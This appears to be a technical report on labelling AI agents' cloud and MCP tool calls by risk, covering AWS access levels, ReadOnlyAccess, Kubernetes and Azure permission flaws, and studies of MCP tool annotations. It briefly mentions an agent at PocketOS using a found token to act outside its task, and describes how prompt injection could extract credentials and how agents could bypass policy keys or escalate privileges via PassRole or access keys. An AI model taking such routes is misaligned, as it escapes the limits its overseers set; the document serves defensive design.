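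An IAM policy names individual permissions and can't refer to an access level, so an administrator who wants to deny agents everything at the Write level has to list each Write permission. AWS's documentation for the service reference includes a command that prints this list for S3. The list goes out of date whenever AWS adds a Write permission. A list of allowed reads, as in the statement above, is safer because the agent can't use a new permission until somebody adds it to the list.

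Lists of forbidden permissions are also easy to get wrong. An AWS sample policy is meant to let agents read S3 but not delete from it. It denies s3:DeleteObject and s3:DeleteBucket but omits s3:DeleteObjectVersion, which allows permanently deleting a particular stored version of a file. If the user has that permission, the agent can still use it.

The managed server also has a `run_script` tool, which runs a short Python program that can make several AWS calls. A single tool call might read a hundred files and delete ten of them, so one label would have to cover both reading and deleting. IAM avoids this problem because the script runs with the user's permissions and AWS checks each request separately. AWS states that the server adds the two keys to all requests, which should include those from scripts.

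However, a policy can only allow or refuse a request. It can't ask the user, as the older server does when REQUIRE_MUTATION_CONSENT is on. In AWS's own demonstration of the managed server, the prompts came from the client, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. It asked Sébastien Stormacq of AWS for permission even for a harmless search of AWS's documentation. A client that remembers approvals by tool name would be too permissive with `call_aws`, since approving it once to list some buckets would also approve deleting them.

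The condition keys can restrict what an agent does through the managed server, but somebody with control over the account's policies has to write those restrictions. If a developer only installs the server, the agent gets all of the developer's permissions. InfoQ quotes one user, the engineer Kunal Parsewar, who complained that there were "no gateways to restrict certain actions or operations".

AWS has also given access levels to some agent tools. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon EKS MCP Server* covers a server for managing clusters of containers and classifies the permission to call its privileged tools as Write. The AWS MCP Server once had similar permissions, including one for calling read-only tools, but no longer checks them. AWS warns that older policies that deny these permissions no longer block access, so a company that relied on one to keep agents out has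 to replace it with a policy that uses condition keys.

The keys show which route a request took, not whether an agent sent it. If an agent finds AWS credentials on the user's computer and runs the AWS CLI itself, as the agent at PocketOS did with Railway's token and `curl`, AWS sees an ordinary request from the user. The same is true of requests through the older server, because servers that customers run themselves don't add the keys automatically. AWS suggests changing the server's code so that it takes on a role with a tag that marks the session as an agent's, and writing policies that check for the tag. AWS also recommends removing the older server when installing the new one, mainly because duplicate tools can confuse an agent. Removing it also helps security, because an agent with both servers could get around a policy based on the condition keys by sending its request through the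 older one.

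## Where do cloud access levels mislead?

A company that restricts an agent by access level relies on AWS to classify each permission sensibly. If it blocks only Write operations, it assumes that reads do little harm. If it requires someone to approve every Write operation, it assumes that these operations are similar enough for one rule to suit them all. AWS's own reference pages contain many exceptions to both assumptions.

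### Write covers a new description and a lost key

AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) holds encryption keys. If a company loses a key, it also loses every file encrypted with it. AWS's KMS reference for its European Sovereign Cloud assigns the Write level to UpdateKeyDescription, ScheduleKeyDeletion, and CancelKeyDeletion, which stops a scheduled deletion. A model that learns to ask permission before every Write would therefore ask before cancelling a mistaken deletion as well as before scheduling one.

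All the actions in this table fit AWS's broad definition of Write:

| Action | What happens | How the user can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Change a key's description | The text changes | Write the old text back, if somebody kept it |
| Disable a key | Programs can't use the key | Enable it again at any time |
| Schedule a key's deletion | Programs can't use the key, and KMS deletes it 7 to 30 days later | Cancel during the waiting period, then enable the key |
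| Start a virtual server | The server runs and AWS charges for it | Stop it, though the charges so far remain |
| Stop a virtual server | Whatever it was running goes offline | Start it again, though data on temporary disks is gone |
| Terminate a virtual server | AWS removes the server and, by default, its main disk | Restore from a backup, if there is one |
| Delete a stored secret | Programs can't read the password or key | Restore it within 7 to 30 days, unless the caller asked for immediate deletion |
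| Add an expiry rule to a bucket | Nothing at first, then S3 deletes files that reach a set age | Remove the rule before the files expire |

The caller who deletes a key or a secret chooses the waiting period, so the same operation can leave a week or a month to recover it. For a secret, the caller can also skip the wait. A reversibility label on "delete a secret" is therefore correct for only some calls, and a labeller has to read the call's arguments to know which.

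The expiry rule is harder to label from a log. Someone who compared the bucket before and after the agent's run would find every file still there. If the rule deletes files after 30 days and most are already older, S3 will start removing them soon after the agent reports success.

The KMS operation DeleteImportedKeyMaterial has no waiting period. It deletes key material that a customer imported from outside KMS, which makes the key unusable immediately. The customer can import the material again only if somebody kept a copy. AWS gives this operation the Write level too, and its name sounds less alarming than ScheduleKeyDeletion.

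Access levels can also overstate risk. Of the 54 KMS operations in AWS's reference, 13 only use a key or generate random data, without changing anything stored in KMS. They include Encrypt, Verify (which checks a signature) and GenerateRandom (which returns random bytes). AWS classes all 13 as Write, so a model trained on those labels would learn that checking a signature is about as serious as deleting the key that made it.

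Decrypt, one of the 13, needs more care than the others. It changes nothing, so Write is the wrong label by AWS's own definition. But it can turn an unreadable file into a list of customers' bank details, which most companies would want some control over. Relabelling Decrypt as Read would make the level more accurate but the agent less cautious. It would be better to record "changes nothing" in one field and "reveals protected data" in another.

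AWS has a more useful tool than access levels for at least one of these operations. An administrator can attach the condition `kms:TrailingDaysWithoutKeyUsage` to the permission to disable a key. Judging by its name, it can limit an agent to disabling keys that have gone unused for a certain time. Disabling an idle key is much less likely to take a service offline than disabling a busy one, but both actions have the same access level.

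### Reads that return credentials

Suppose an agent is investigating a slow website and reads the site's settings from Parameter Store, an AWS service for configuration values. The settings include the password for the customer database. The request changed nothing, so the label "read-only" is correct. But the agent can now log in to the database directly, where the limits on its AWS permissions may not apply. The agent at PocketOS used a token it had found while working on something else.

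AWS warns that some read-only operations return credentials, but a labeller can't tell which ones from the access level. Cloudsplaining is an open-source tool that checks AWS policies for risky permissions. Its *Credentials Exposure* documentation lists 27 permissions for operations that return credentials.

The list is a good starting point, but a labeller shouldn't copy it unchecked. It mixes reads with changes such as iam:CreateAccessKey, which makes a new key for a user and which AWS already classes as Write. It also includes iam:UpdateAccessKey, which switches an existing key on or off but doesn't return one. The list is incomplete too, since it includes the permission to get a login token for AWS's container registry but not the equivalent permission for CodeArtifact, AWS's store for software packages.

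Montoro (2022), in *Unwanted Permissions that may impact security when using the ReadOnlyAccess policy*, ran Cloudsplaining on AWS's ready-made ReadOnlyAccess policy. The tool flagged 13 permissions. They differ a lot in how much power they hand over:

| Permission in ReadOnlyAccess | What the caller gets | What the caller can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| ssm:GetParameter | A value from Parameter Store | Whatever the value unlocks, if it is a password |
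| cognito-identity:GetCredentialsForIdentity | Credentials for a user identity of an application | Whatever that identity can do |
| ec2:GetPasswordData | The encrypted administrator password of a Windows server | Nothing, without the private key that decrypts it |
| ecr:GetAuthorizationToken | A 12-hour token for a container registry | Only what the caller could already do there |
| sts:GetSessionToken | Temporary credentials for the same user | Roughly what the caller could already do |

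The last two matter for an agent even though the caller gains no new rights, because the credentials arrive as text. They can end up in a log or a bug report, and an attacker can use prompt injection to ask for them. Someone else can then use them from another computer after the agent's run has finished. A risk label should separate credentials that add rights from those that only copy existing rights, and both should be in a different class from listing buckets.

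Montoro and colleagues at the security company Tempest then found another 28 permissions that an attacker could misuse, for a total of 41. Most of the additions return data, such as the results of a database query or a screenshot of a server. Read-only policies are largely meant to allow this, so these additions are less surprising than the original 13.

Montoro blames administrators who attach the policy without checking what it grants, often for an outside company such as a consultancy or a software supplier, rather than the policy itself. This is fair to AWS, because the policy's name is accurate. But the name can still mislead anyone who uses it as a risk label, since most people will read no more of the policy than the words "read-only".

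### ReadOnlyAccess in 2026

AWS recommends this policy for read-only agents, so its current contents matter more than the 2022 version. AWS's *ReadOnlyAccess* lists version 185 of the policy, edited on 18 May 2026. This version still allows all 13 permissions that Cloudsplaining flagged, some by name and others through wildcards such as `ssm:Get*`. It also allows at least eight of the 27 permissions on Cloudsplaining's current list.

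In Secrets Manager, AWS's main service for storing passwords, the policy lets its holder list secrets and read their descriptions and access policies, but not the secrets themselves. The policy has no such exception for Parameter Store, so an agent may be able to read a database password there that it couldn't read in Secrets Manager. The agent's role has the same label in both cases, even though the password's safety depends on where a developer stored it.

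SpecterOps' *AWS ReadOnlyAccess* (2021), an early critique by a security company, reported that the ReadOnlyAccess policy was enough to read encrypted parameters. It then added a correction that this works only if the customer used AWS's default key. If the customer chose another key, an agent can't read the parameters unless it also has permission to decrypt with that key.

The policy also allows some operations with side effects, such as receiving messages from SQS, AWS's queue service. When a program receives a message, SQS temporarily hides it from other programs so that two of them don't process the same job. An agent that looks through a queue of orders could therefore delay some of them. The policy handles one type of S3 storage better, because it checks the arguments and allows opening a session only in read-only mode.

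SpecterOps was most concerned about changes over time. Its article describes an imaginary company that gives a large group of employees ReadOnlyAccess but blocks everything in IAM so that they can't study who has access to what. In February 2020, AWS added a permission to ReadOnlyAccess for AWS Config, a service that records how an account is set up. The employees could then find the same access policies in those records, although the company had changed nothing.

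The policy was at version 78 when SpecterOps wrote about it in August 2021 and at version 86 in Montoro's tests. Between Montoro's article and May 2026, AWS released 99 versions, or about one every two weeks. AWS can also make mistakes in its ready-made policies. Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) recall in *Permissions on the Loose* that in December 2021 AWS accidentally added s3:GetObject to the policy for its support staff, which was meant to show them information about files but not the contents. Anyone who labels an agent's role as read-only should also record the policy's version.

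SpecterOps calls ReadOnlyAccess "Admin lite" and recommends writing a policy with only the permissions a role needs. The nickname exaggerates the risk for an account that keeps its passwords in Secrets Manager. The advice is still sound for an agent, because it usually needs only a few services and ReadOnlyAccess gives it read access to hundreds.

### Odd levels in AWS's access system

Permissions management should work best in IAM itself. AWS's reference for IAM gives that level to 23 permissions, all of which are also Write. Some of the neighbouring permissions are only Write, although they can have much the same effect:

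| Write only | Permissions management and Write |
|---|---|
| Add a user to a group (AddUserToGroup) | Attach a policy to a group (AttachGroupPolicy) |
| Create an access key for a user (CreateAccessKey) | Attach a policy to a user (AttachUserPolicy) |
| Create a role and specify who can take it on (CreateRole) | Change who can take on an existing role (UpdateAssumeRolePolicy) |
| Change the account's password rules (UpdateAccountPasswordPolicy) | Delete the account's password rules (DeleteAccountPasswordPolicy) |

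AWS assigns different access levels to two actions that an agent could use to make a colleague an administrator. It classifies attaching the administrator policy to the colleague's account as Permissions management, but adding the colleague to the administrators' group as Write, the same level as renaming an encryption key's alias. Creating an access key for an existing administrator is also classified as Write, even though it gives the agent that administrator's permissions.

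The permission iam:PassRole also has only the Write access level. It lets the holder give a role to an AWS service, such as a virtual server. If the agent can run programs on that server, it can use the role's rights, which may be much broader than the agent's own.

Deleting an account's password rules is classed as Permissions management, but replacing them with weak ones is not. Neither operation changes what anyone may do in the account, so both probably belong under Write.

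That deletion is the only odd member of the class. The other 22 permissions all deal with policies, limits on a user's or role's rights, or rules about who can take on a role. The four Permissions management operations in KMS fit too. One of them, CreateGrant, lets somebody use a key without any change to a policy, and a script that searched for the word "policy" would miss it. A labeller can therefore generally trust AWS's Permissions management label, but an operation that AWS labels only as Write may still change who can do what.

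The access level that covers attaching a policy also covers detaching one, so it doesn't show whether an action grants or removes access. Detaching a policy may lock a colleague out, or it may remove access that a former employee should have lost months ago. Removing a permissions boundary, which caps what a user can do, usually lets the user do more, even though the operation's name starts with "Delete". Grouping these actions is still reasonable, because an agent should probably ask before taking any of them.

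AWS's levels for reading tags also vary, but this matters less. Reading the tags on an S3 bucket is classed as Read, while reading the tags on an IAM role or a KMS key is classed as List. No action that reads tags in IAM or KMS has the Tagging level, so in those two services Tagging does indicate a change.

Anyone who builds labels from these levels will want to correct some of them. Policy Sentry, an open-source program that writes AWS policies from access levels, has a separate file for overriding AWS's classifications. A labeller can keep a similar file that records the original level, the corrected level, the reason and the date. If AWS later makes the same correction, the labeller can see that the override is no longer needed.

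### When the class comes from the HTTP method

AWS names a few permissions after HTTP methods, such as es:ESHttpGet, which allows GET requests to its search service. Other systems classify nearly everything by HTTP method, so their permissions are misleading wherever the method is. On websites, a GET that deletes something is usually a developer's mistake, but in Kubernetes a technical standard required the misleading GET.

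Kubernetes is a system for running software in containers across many machines, which it calls nodes. A program called the kubelet runs on each node and accepts requests over HTTPS. It decides whether to allow a request roughly as follows:

1. It turns the HTTP method into a verb. GET becomes "get" and POST becomes "create".
2. It turns the path into a resource. A few paths have their own resource, such as `nodes/metrics` for performance figures. The rest fall under a general one called `nodes/proxy`.
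3. It checks whether the caller has permission to use that verb on that resource.

One of the paths under `nodes/proxy` runs a command inside a container. This needs a two-way connection, commonly a WebSocket, and the WebSocket standard requires the connection to start with a GET. The kubelet therefore checked for "get" permission and ran the command without also checking for "create" permission. It refused a POST from the same caller to the same path.

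In early 2026, security researchers showed that anyone with "get" on `nodes/proxy` could run commands in any container on the nodes they could reach, according to Kubernetes (2026). Monitoring tools often have that permission to read performance figures. Kubernetes warns that dozens of widely used installation packages grant it by default, and that commands sent this way can go unlogged. Someone who labelled the permission by its verb would have marked it as read-only, even though it allows arbitrary commands.

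When a researcher reported the behaviour, the Kubernetes project treated it as intended. But it strengthened the warnings about `nodes/proxy` in its documentation page *Kubelet authentication/authorization* on 28 January 2026. Version 1.36, in April, made a set of narrower permissions a permanent feature. A monitoring tool can now ask for `nodes/metrics` and `nodes/stats`, which don't let it run commands.

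This improves the second step but does not change the first. For several paths, the kubelet now checks the narrower permission and then falls back to `nodes/proxy`, so existing tools keep working. A tool with an old `nodes/proxy` permission therefore keeps its unintended power until an administrator replaces the permission. "Get" on `nodes/proxy` should have the same risk label as running a command.

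Microsoft's Azure had the opposite problem, a GET request that changed nothing but returned a secret. Many Azure roles allow every `read` permission, which covers GET requests but not POST. Azure can therefore prevent those roles from calling an operation that returns a secret by using POST for it, even though the operation only looks something up.

Token Security's *Azure's Role Roulette* (2025) reported that several of Azure's built-in roles granted more than Microsoft intended, and that a flaw in an Azure interface exposed the keys for VPN connections between a company's own network and its cloud account. Together, the two problems could let a user with few rights reach both the company's cloud systems and its internal network.

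According to a summary of *Permission Impossible* (2025), a conference talk by Token Security's Simon, the operation that returned an Azure VPN key used GET where it should have used POST, so a role with read access could call it. Microsoft rated the flaw important and patched it. Ten built-in roles, including Log Analytics Reader, could read almost everything in an Azure account's settings, though that role's name suggests much narrower access.

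GET was arguably the right method for looking up a key under the HTTP standard. It was wrong only because Azure relies on the HTTP method to protect secrets. Someone who labels Azure calls can't assume that a developer who followed the HTTP standard also followed Azure's convention, because the two conflict on reads that return secrets, which are the reads that matter most.

The problem seems to have come back in another part of Azure. *Read-Only Is a Lie* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, 2026) described a user whose only role was Global Reader, which is meant for people such as auditors. The user sent one GET request and received a working secret belonging to the software that connects a company's own user directory to Microsoft's cloud. That secret led to further credentials, including one that allowed writing. An agent that summarises an account's settings could retrieve such a secret without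 looking for it.

### Sorting permissions by what an attacker could do

Yeboah-Duako and Datta studied 789 open-source applications that run as short functions on AWS. They compared the permissions developers had granted with the ones the code appeared to need. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. To describe the danger, they sorted permissions by what an attacker could do after taking over the application, rather than by AWS's access levels.

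The nine categories are reconnaissance, data exfiltration, data destruction, credential access, privilege escalation, data tampering, denial of service, resource hijacking and defence evasion (such as switching off a security log). A program assigns each permission to a category in two stages. It first checks a short list of special cases, such as kms:Decrypt, which goes to credential access. If none applies, it looks for keywords in a fixed order and uses the first match. A permission that matches nothing goes into Other.

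These rules separate server operations that AWS groups together as Write. They classify starting a server as resource hijacking, stopping it as denial of service, and terminating it as data destruction. They also identify some of the Write permissions that change who can do what, such as AddUserToGroup and PassRole.

For other permissions, the rules do worse than AWS. The right-hand column in this table shows the results of applying the rules as the paper states them, but the researchers' program may look for more keywords than the paper gives as examples.

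| Permission | AWS access level | Category under the paper's rules |
|---|---|---|
| s3:GetObject | Read | Data exfiltration |
| s3:DeleteBucket | Write | Data destruction |
| iam:AddUserToGroup | Write | Privilege escalation |
| iam:CreateAccessKey | Write | Other |
| kms:Decrypt | Write | Credential access |
| kms:GenerateRandom | Write | Other |
| kms:ScheduleKeyDeletion | Write | Other |
| kms:CreateGrant | Permissions management, Write | Other |
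| s3:PutBucketPolicy | Permissions management, Write | Data tampering |

ScheduleKeyDeletion is classed as Other, alongside GenerateRandom, because the rules match "delete" but not "Deletion". A labeller who treated Other as harmless would wrongly label one of the most destructive operations in AWS as safe. Adding "deletion" to the rules would fix this case, but operations with delayed effects are harder to classify. An S3 expiry rule deletes objects later, but it counts as data tampering because its permission name starts with "Put" and doesn't mention deletion.

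The last row shows what AWS's classification does well. The paper's rule for privilege escalation covers only four services, not including S3, so making a private bucket public gets the same category as changing the bucket's tags. AWS classifies the first as Permissions management and the second as Tagging. For this one distinction, AWS developers' knowledge of what each operation does is more useful than a list of keywords.

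Yeboah-Duako and Datta found permissions that would let an attacker tamper with data in 76.6% of the applications, exfiltrate it in 59.9% and destroy it in 41.3%. These figures describe what an attacker could do, and most of the permissions behind them are ordinary ones for reading and saving data. The privilege escalation results are inconsistent, with one passage giving 21.4% of applications and another giving 93 applications, which would be 11.8% of 789. The researchers checked whether some applications still worked with fewer permissions, but they don't report comparing the categories with human judgement.

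The categories work better for choosing an agent's permissions than for labeling its calls. An attacker can take over an agent through prompt injection, so it makes sense to consider the worst use of each permission before granting it. But that worst use is a poor guide to the risk of any single call. Under these rules, every file the agent opens in S3 counts as potential data exfiltration, so most warnings would be false alarms.

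Comparing the two classifications can still help a labeller. If AWS classifies a permission as Permissions management, the label should stay high whatever the keyword rules indicate. If AWS classifies it only as Write but the keyword rules indicate destruction, credentials or privilege escalation, the label should go up. A person needs to review permissions that are Write at AWS and Other under the keyword rules, since that group includes both requesting random numbers and deleting a key.

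## How well do declared labels match what tools do?

Someone who wants to reuse developers' tool labels needs to know how many tools have one, whether the labels help distinguish risky tools from harmless ones, and whether they are right. If a shop's server marks all twenty of its tools as read-only, for example, every tool has a label, but a client can't use the labels to decide which tools to watch, and the one on `delete_order` is wrong. Researchers have counted labeled MCP tools several times but have checked much less often whether the labels are right.

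### How many tools have a label?

The largest count comes from *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026). Trofimov and Novikov took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026 and requested tool lists from all 9,234 servers with a remote address. About half responded, listing 98,291 tools in total. The researchers recorded the four hints on each tool but did not run any of them.

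One publisher, pipeworx-io, accounts for 45.0% of these tools, and all of its tools have all four hints. This changes some of the results a lot:

| Share of tools | All 98,291 tools | Without pipeworx-io |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| Marked read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world | 39.9% | 7.3% |
| destructiveHint on a tool that isn't read-only | 12.9% | 11.7% |
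| destructiveHint set to true on such a tool | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The right-hand column is the better guide to what developers usually do, because one publisher supplies nearly half the tools in the whole registry, and most of that publisher's tools have the same four values.

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, randomly selected 400 servers that run on the user's own computer and tried to start each one once, without repairing any. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, of which 1,626 (58.8%) had no annotations. In a hand-picked set of well-known servers, 41.5% of tools had none, so a study of popular servers will make labelling look more common than it is.

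A third study, *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), found annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools (17.5%). The three studies sampled different groups of servers, so their results don't contradict each other, but none of their percentages can be taken as the rate for MCP as a whole.

Afsar also found that developers label either all of a server's tools or none of them. Of the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 had annotations on every tool and 122 had none. A missing label therefore reflects how the developer built the server and doesn't indicate what the tool does.

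### How many labels are informative?

In the registry census of 98,291 tools, 65.8% had a destructiveHint, the only hint that deals with damage. Most of those tools were read-only, and the hint means nothing on a read-only tool. Only 12.9% of all tools had a destructiveHint that could affect a client's decision. About a quarter of those, roughly 3,000 tools, had it set to true.

Excluding pipeworx-io hardly changes the 12.9% and 3.1% in the table, because the shares among that publisher's own tools are similar. These two figures are probably the census's most useful results for anyone looking for examples of destructive tools, because they show that a very large collection yields few of them.

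Developers who add hints usually vary them somewhat between tools. Among servers with several tools and at least one hint, 76.7% used more than one combination of values. But the distinctions are coarse. On the median server with hints, 79.4% of the tools shared the same combination.

### Are the labels right?

Developers declared 3.1% of the tools in the census destructive, but the share that are actually destructive may differ. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked declarations against what tools do by reading the code of MCP servers.

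A tool counted as destructive if some call to it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. This definition is broader than MCP's because it includes some tools that only add something, such as one that emails customers.

The researchers took 1,000 code repositories from the official registry, choosing the 200 with the most GitHub stars and 800 others at random. A rule-based program found 16,711 tools in them and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive. The researchers excluded 100 flagged tools they had used to develop the program and selected 366 of the rest for closer reading.

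Two AI models from different companies, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, independently classified each of these tools as destructive or not, based on its code. They agreed on 89% of the tools, and a third model, Claude Opus 5.5, classified the rest. The result was 269 destructive tools and 97 non-destructive ones.

Two people then labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' labels. They were sure about 56 and agreed with the models on 51 of those. In all five disagreements, the models had labelled the action destructive, while the people considered it reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. Yao and colleagues estimate that correcting this error would reduce their count of destructive tools by about 12%. The check was less likely to find destructive tools that the models had missed, because the models had labelled only 12 of the 60 tools non-destructive.

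The flagging program's results suggest that labeling tools by name would miss many destructive ones. The program looked for verbs such as "delete" or "send" unless the name started with a reading verb such as "get", and it also checked annotations, descriptions and confirmation steps. In 40 of the repositories, the two models found 1,519 tools, of which 319 were destructive. The program flagged only 54 of the 319. It failed to find 131 of them in the code, often because a framework or a table generated them, and it found the other 188 but did not flag 134 of those.

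Yao and colleagues estimate that 70% of destructive tools have neither a "destructive" annotation nor a confirmation step on the server (95% confidence interval: 43% to 88%). A client that follows MCP's cautious defaults will treat such a tool as safe only if the developer has declared it safe.

### What if every client relied on the labels?

Yao and colleagues estimated how often that would happen. They paired each of the 269 destructive tools with 41 open-source clients (25 applications and 16 toolkits for building agents). For each pair, they worked out from the code whether the default settings would require a person to approve a call. They weighted the tools to represent the wider registry.

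At present the labels have little influence, because 32 of the 41 clients have no approval step by default. A "destructive" hint made no difference in 39 of them. The researchers then calculated what would happen if every client asked the user unless the tool's developer had declared it read-only or non-destructive:

| Share of tool–application pairs | Current defaults | Ask unless declared safe |
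|---|---|---|
| Destructive tool runs without approval | 60.7% | 5.4% |
| Client or server asks about a non-destructive tool | 32.5% | 82.6% |

The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools that the developer declared safe and that the server doesn't ask the user to confirm. The figure is the same for all 41 clients as for the applications, because the clients would no longer differ in when they ask. Adding the destructive tools that the researchers' program missed raises it to at least 10.6% across all 41 clients.

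Most of the improvement comes from treating a missing label as a warning, which is also why prompts for non-destructive tools become so common. The 82.6% covers only tools that the program had flagged as possibly destructive and the models then cleared, so the rate for ordinary reads could differ. The figures also weight every application equally and don't account for how often people use a tool.

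A stricter client could prompt the user before running any tool not declared read-only. According to Yao and colleagues, the client would then also prompt for destructive tools wrongly declared non-destructive, but users would see even more prompts.

Based on these estimates, there may also be about one destructive tool with the wrong label for every two with the right one. About 20% of all destructive tools have a "destructive" annotation but no confirmation step, and at least 10.6% are declared safe. The ratio is very uncertain because the interval for the 20% runs from 6% to 44%, and because some tools with a confirmation step also have the annotation.

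Some of the apparent errors may be correct labels. A developer who declares an email tool non-destructive is following MCP's definition, and one who declares a renaming tool non-destructive may be right where the AI models were wrong. To find out how many developers mislabelled their tools, someone would have to check each tool declared safe against MCP's definition.

### Labels based on consequences

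In *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) rated tools by the consequences of their actions instead of by declared hints. They rated 6,108 tools from two research collections, UltraTool and Seal-Tools. They wanted to keep tool-selection software from offering an agent risky tools that the task doesn't need.

| Level | What the tool can do | Tools |
|---|---|---|
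| L1, safe | Read, with no side effects or access to sensitive data | 3,765 (61.6%) |
| L2, low | Make minor reversible changes, or read personal data that isn't sensitive | 1,996 (32.7%) |
| L3, medium | Read sensitive data or make lasting changes | 206 (3.4%) |
| L4, high | Act irreversibly, or use security controls or system-level permissions | 135 (2.2%) |
| L5, critical | Cause large-scale harm, system intrusion or severe loss of privacy | 6 (0.1%) |

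This scale covers disclosure as well as damage, unlike the HTTP method and destructiveHint, so reading a customer's medical record ranks as riskier than reading a weather forecast.

Three AI models rated each tool from its name and description. The researchers used the middle rating when the ratings were one level apart and chose the rating themselves when the gap was larger. All three models agreed on 84.4% of the tools in Seal-Tools but only 45.7% of those in UltraTool, where the descriptions are often vaguer.

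A person who hadn't seen the final labels then rated 150 tools and chose the same level for 60.0% of them. This is weak support for the labels, because most of the tools are L1 and marking every tool L1 would match about 62% of them. Most of the largest disagreements were about tools with loosely described access to personal, financial or health data, which the person rated as riskier than their labels. A scale based on consequences can therefore include privacy, but raters may need to know exactly what data a tool returns to agree.

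Li and colleagues give each tool one level for all its calls, while Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, rates each call separately. In that paper, a small language model on the user's device hands difficult steps to a stronger model, and the risk of the proposed call is one factor in when it does so.

The table compares Younesi's four tiers with the two definitions of "destructive" for one example of each:

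| Tier | Meaning | Example | Destructive for MCP? | Destructive for Yao and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Only reads | Search a calendar | No | No |
| R1 | Reversible, with little impact | Create an email draft | No | No |
| R2 | Visible to outsiders, or affects money or privacy | Email somebody outside the company | No | Yes |
| R3 | Destructive or hard to reverse | Permanently delete a file | Yes | Yes |

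A tool's tier can change with its arguments. A narrow search may be R0, while a request to export everything through the same endpoint belongs in a higher tier. Younesi also distinguishes bulk deletion with a filter from bulk deletion without one. Under this approach, two DeleteObjects calls in the storage clean-up task could have different labels.

It is not yet clear that the tiers help. In a test with 52 tasks, Younesi compared the system with and without risk information, keeping the number of steps handed to the stronger model the same. The system completed 82.7% of the tasks either way. It took two wrong actions in tier R2 or above with the risk information and three without it. Younesi considers this difference too small to be conclusive, and the test contained no R3 actions.

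### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared labels based on HTTP methods or cloud access levels with the observed effects of the calls. Researchers nevertheless use similar labels to evaluate agents. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a gateway records which of an agent's calls are reads and which are writes. It relies on MCP's read-only declaration for tools and on verbs such as "describe", "list" or "get" at the start of operation names. If a label is wrong, the gateway could record a write as a read, or a read as a write.

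The closest study of this question for HTTP is *Validating HTTP Semantics in REST APIs With Constructed Call Sequence Scenarios* (Sahin and Arcuri, 2026), which used automated tests to check whether 36 open-source web APIs followed the HTTP standard. To test a DELETE, for example, the software fetches an item with a GET, deletes it and tries to fetch it again. If all three requests succeed, the deletion didn't work.

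The software found about 166 faults, but 133 of them only concerned the list of methods that a server reports as available. Three of the others are relevant to risk labels:

| Fault | Interfaces affected | Which label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A successful DELETE leaves the item in place | 3 | "Destructive" is a false alarm |
| A PUT keeps old values that it should have replaced | 9 | "Destructive" may overstate the loss |
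| Repeating a PUT has a further effect | 1 | "Safe to retry" is wrong |

The last fault was in an interface called tracking-system, where each PUT to `/assignments/update` adds another assignment. A client that retries after a lost connection could create duplicates without the user noticing. More than half of the DELETE faults were in WebGoat, a teaching application with deliberate security flaws, so they are weak evidence about ordinary services.

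Sahin and Arcuri didn't test whether GET requests change anything, although they mention seeing interfaces where a GET created something. They also report the number of faults but not the number of DELETEs or PUTs they managed to test, so readers can't calculate error rates for labels from their results.

A study that measured those error rates could work as follows:

1. Collect calls from real agent runs, with their arguments, in proportion to how often agents make them. Record each call's HTTP method, its access level if it has one, and the label that follows from each.
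2. Set up test accounts with realistic data. Before each call, record the stored data, permissions, outgoing messages and charges.
3. Make the call and record everything again. Repeat the procedure without the call, to identify changes that would have happened anyway.
4. Try to undo the change with the user's own access, and note the time and cost. Check again later for delayed effects, such as those of an expiry rule.
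5. Ask people who haven't seen the method, access level or label to judge how much the change or disclosure matters.

The second step needs access to the inside of the service. *Exploring Behaviours of RESTful APIs in an Industrial Setting* (2023) describes a simpler approach that sends the same GET before and after an operation and compares the responses. This detects a new product in a shop's catalogue, but it would miss an email the operation sent or a charge to the customer's card. *Deemon* similarly reports that security scanners that work only from the outside can't reliably tell when a request has changed something on the server.

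Test accounts have limits too, because no real people react to what happens in them. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent that sends a supplier an offer and withdraws it after the supplier has acted on it. A test would show that the agent can withdraw the offer, but not what the supplier did in the meantime.

The results should include the share of "harmless" labels that are wrong (false-safe) and the share of "consequential" labels that are wrong (false alarms), with separate figures for lasting changes, disclosure and cost. Measuring the false-safe share takes a large sample because harmful GETs are probably rare. If researchers test *n* randomly chosen GETs and none does harm, they can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 3/*n*. To show that fewer than one GET in 1,000 does harm, they would need about 3,000 tests with no harmful results.

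## How can inherited labels be used in training data?

Nobody has measured how often inherited labels are wrong, so anyone who trains a model on them should treat them as guesses. These guesses are easy to collect and can still be useful. Researchers have developed ways to combine several unreliable labelling rules, estimate how reliable each one is and train a model on the result. Labels based on HTTP methods and access levels only partly suit this approach, because their errors follow a pattern that a model can learn.

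### Rules that vote

Weak supervision means training a model on labels from rules or other imperfect sources instead of labels that people have checked. Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016), in *Data Programming*, introduced a general method for it. A developer writes several small programs, each of which looks at an example and either votes for a label or abstains. For tool calls, three such rules could be:

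| Rule | Votes "harmless" | Votes "consequential" | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP method | GET | Any other method | Never |
| AWS access level | List or Read | Any other level | The call doesn't go to AWS |
| Operation name | Never | Contains "delete", "send" or "pay" | Any other name |

Deleting an order in the imaginary shop gets two votes for "consequential" and one abstention. The simplest way to combine votes is to take the majority and ignore abstentions. *WRENCH* (2021), a benchmark for weak supervision, compares this method with others. Some methods instead give more weight to the more accurate rules. They can estimate each rule's accuracy from how often the rules agree, without any correct labels.

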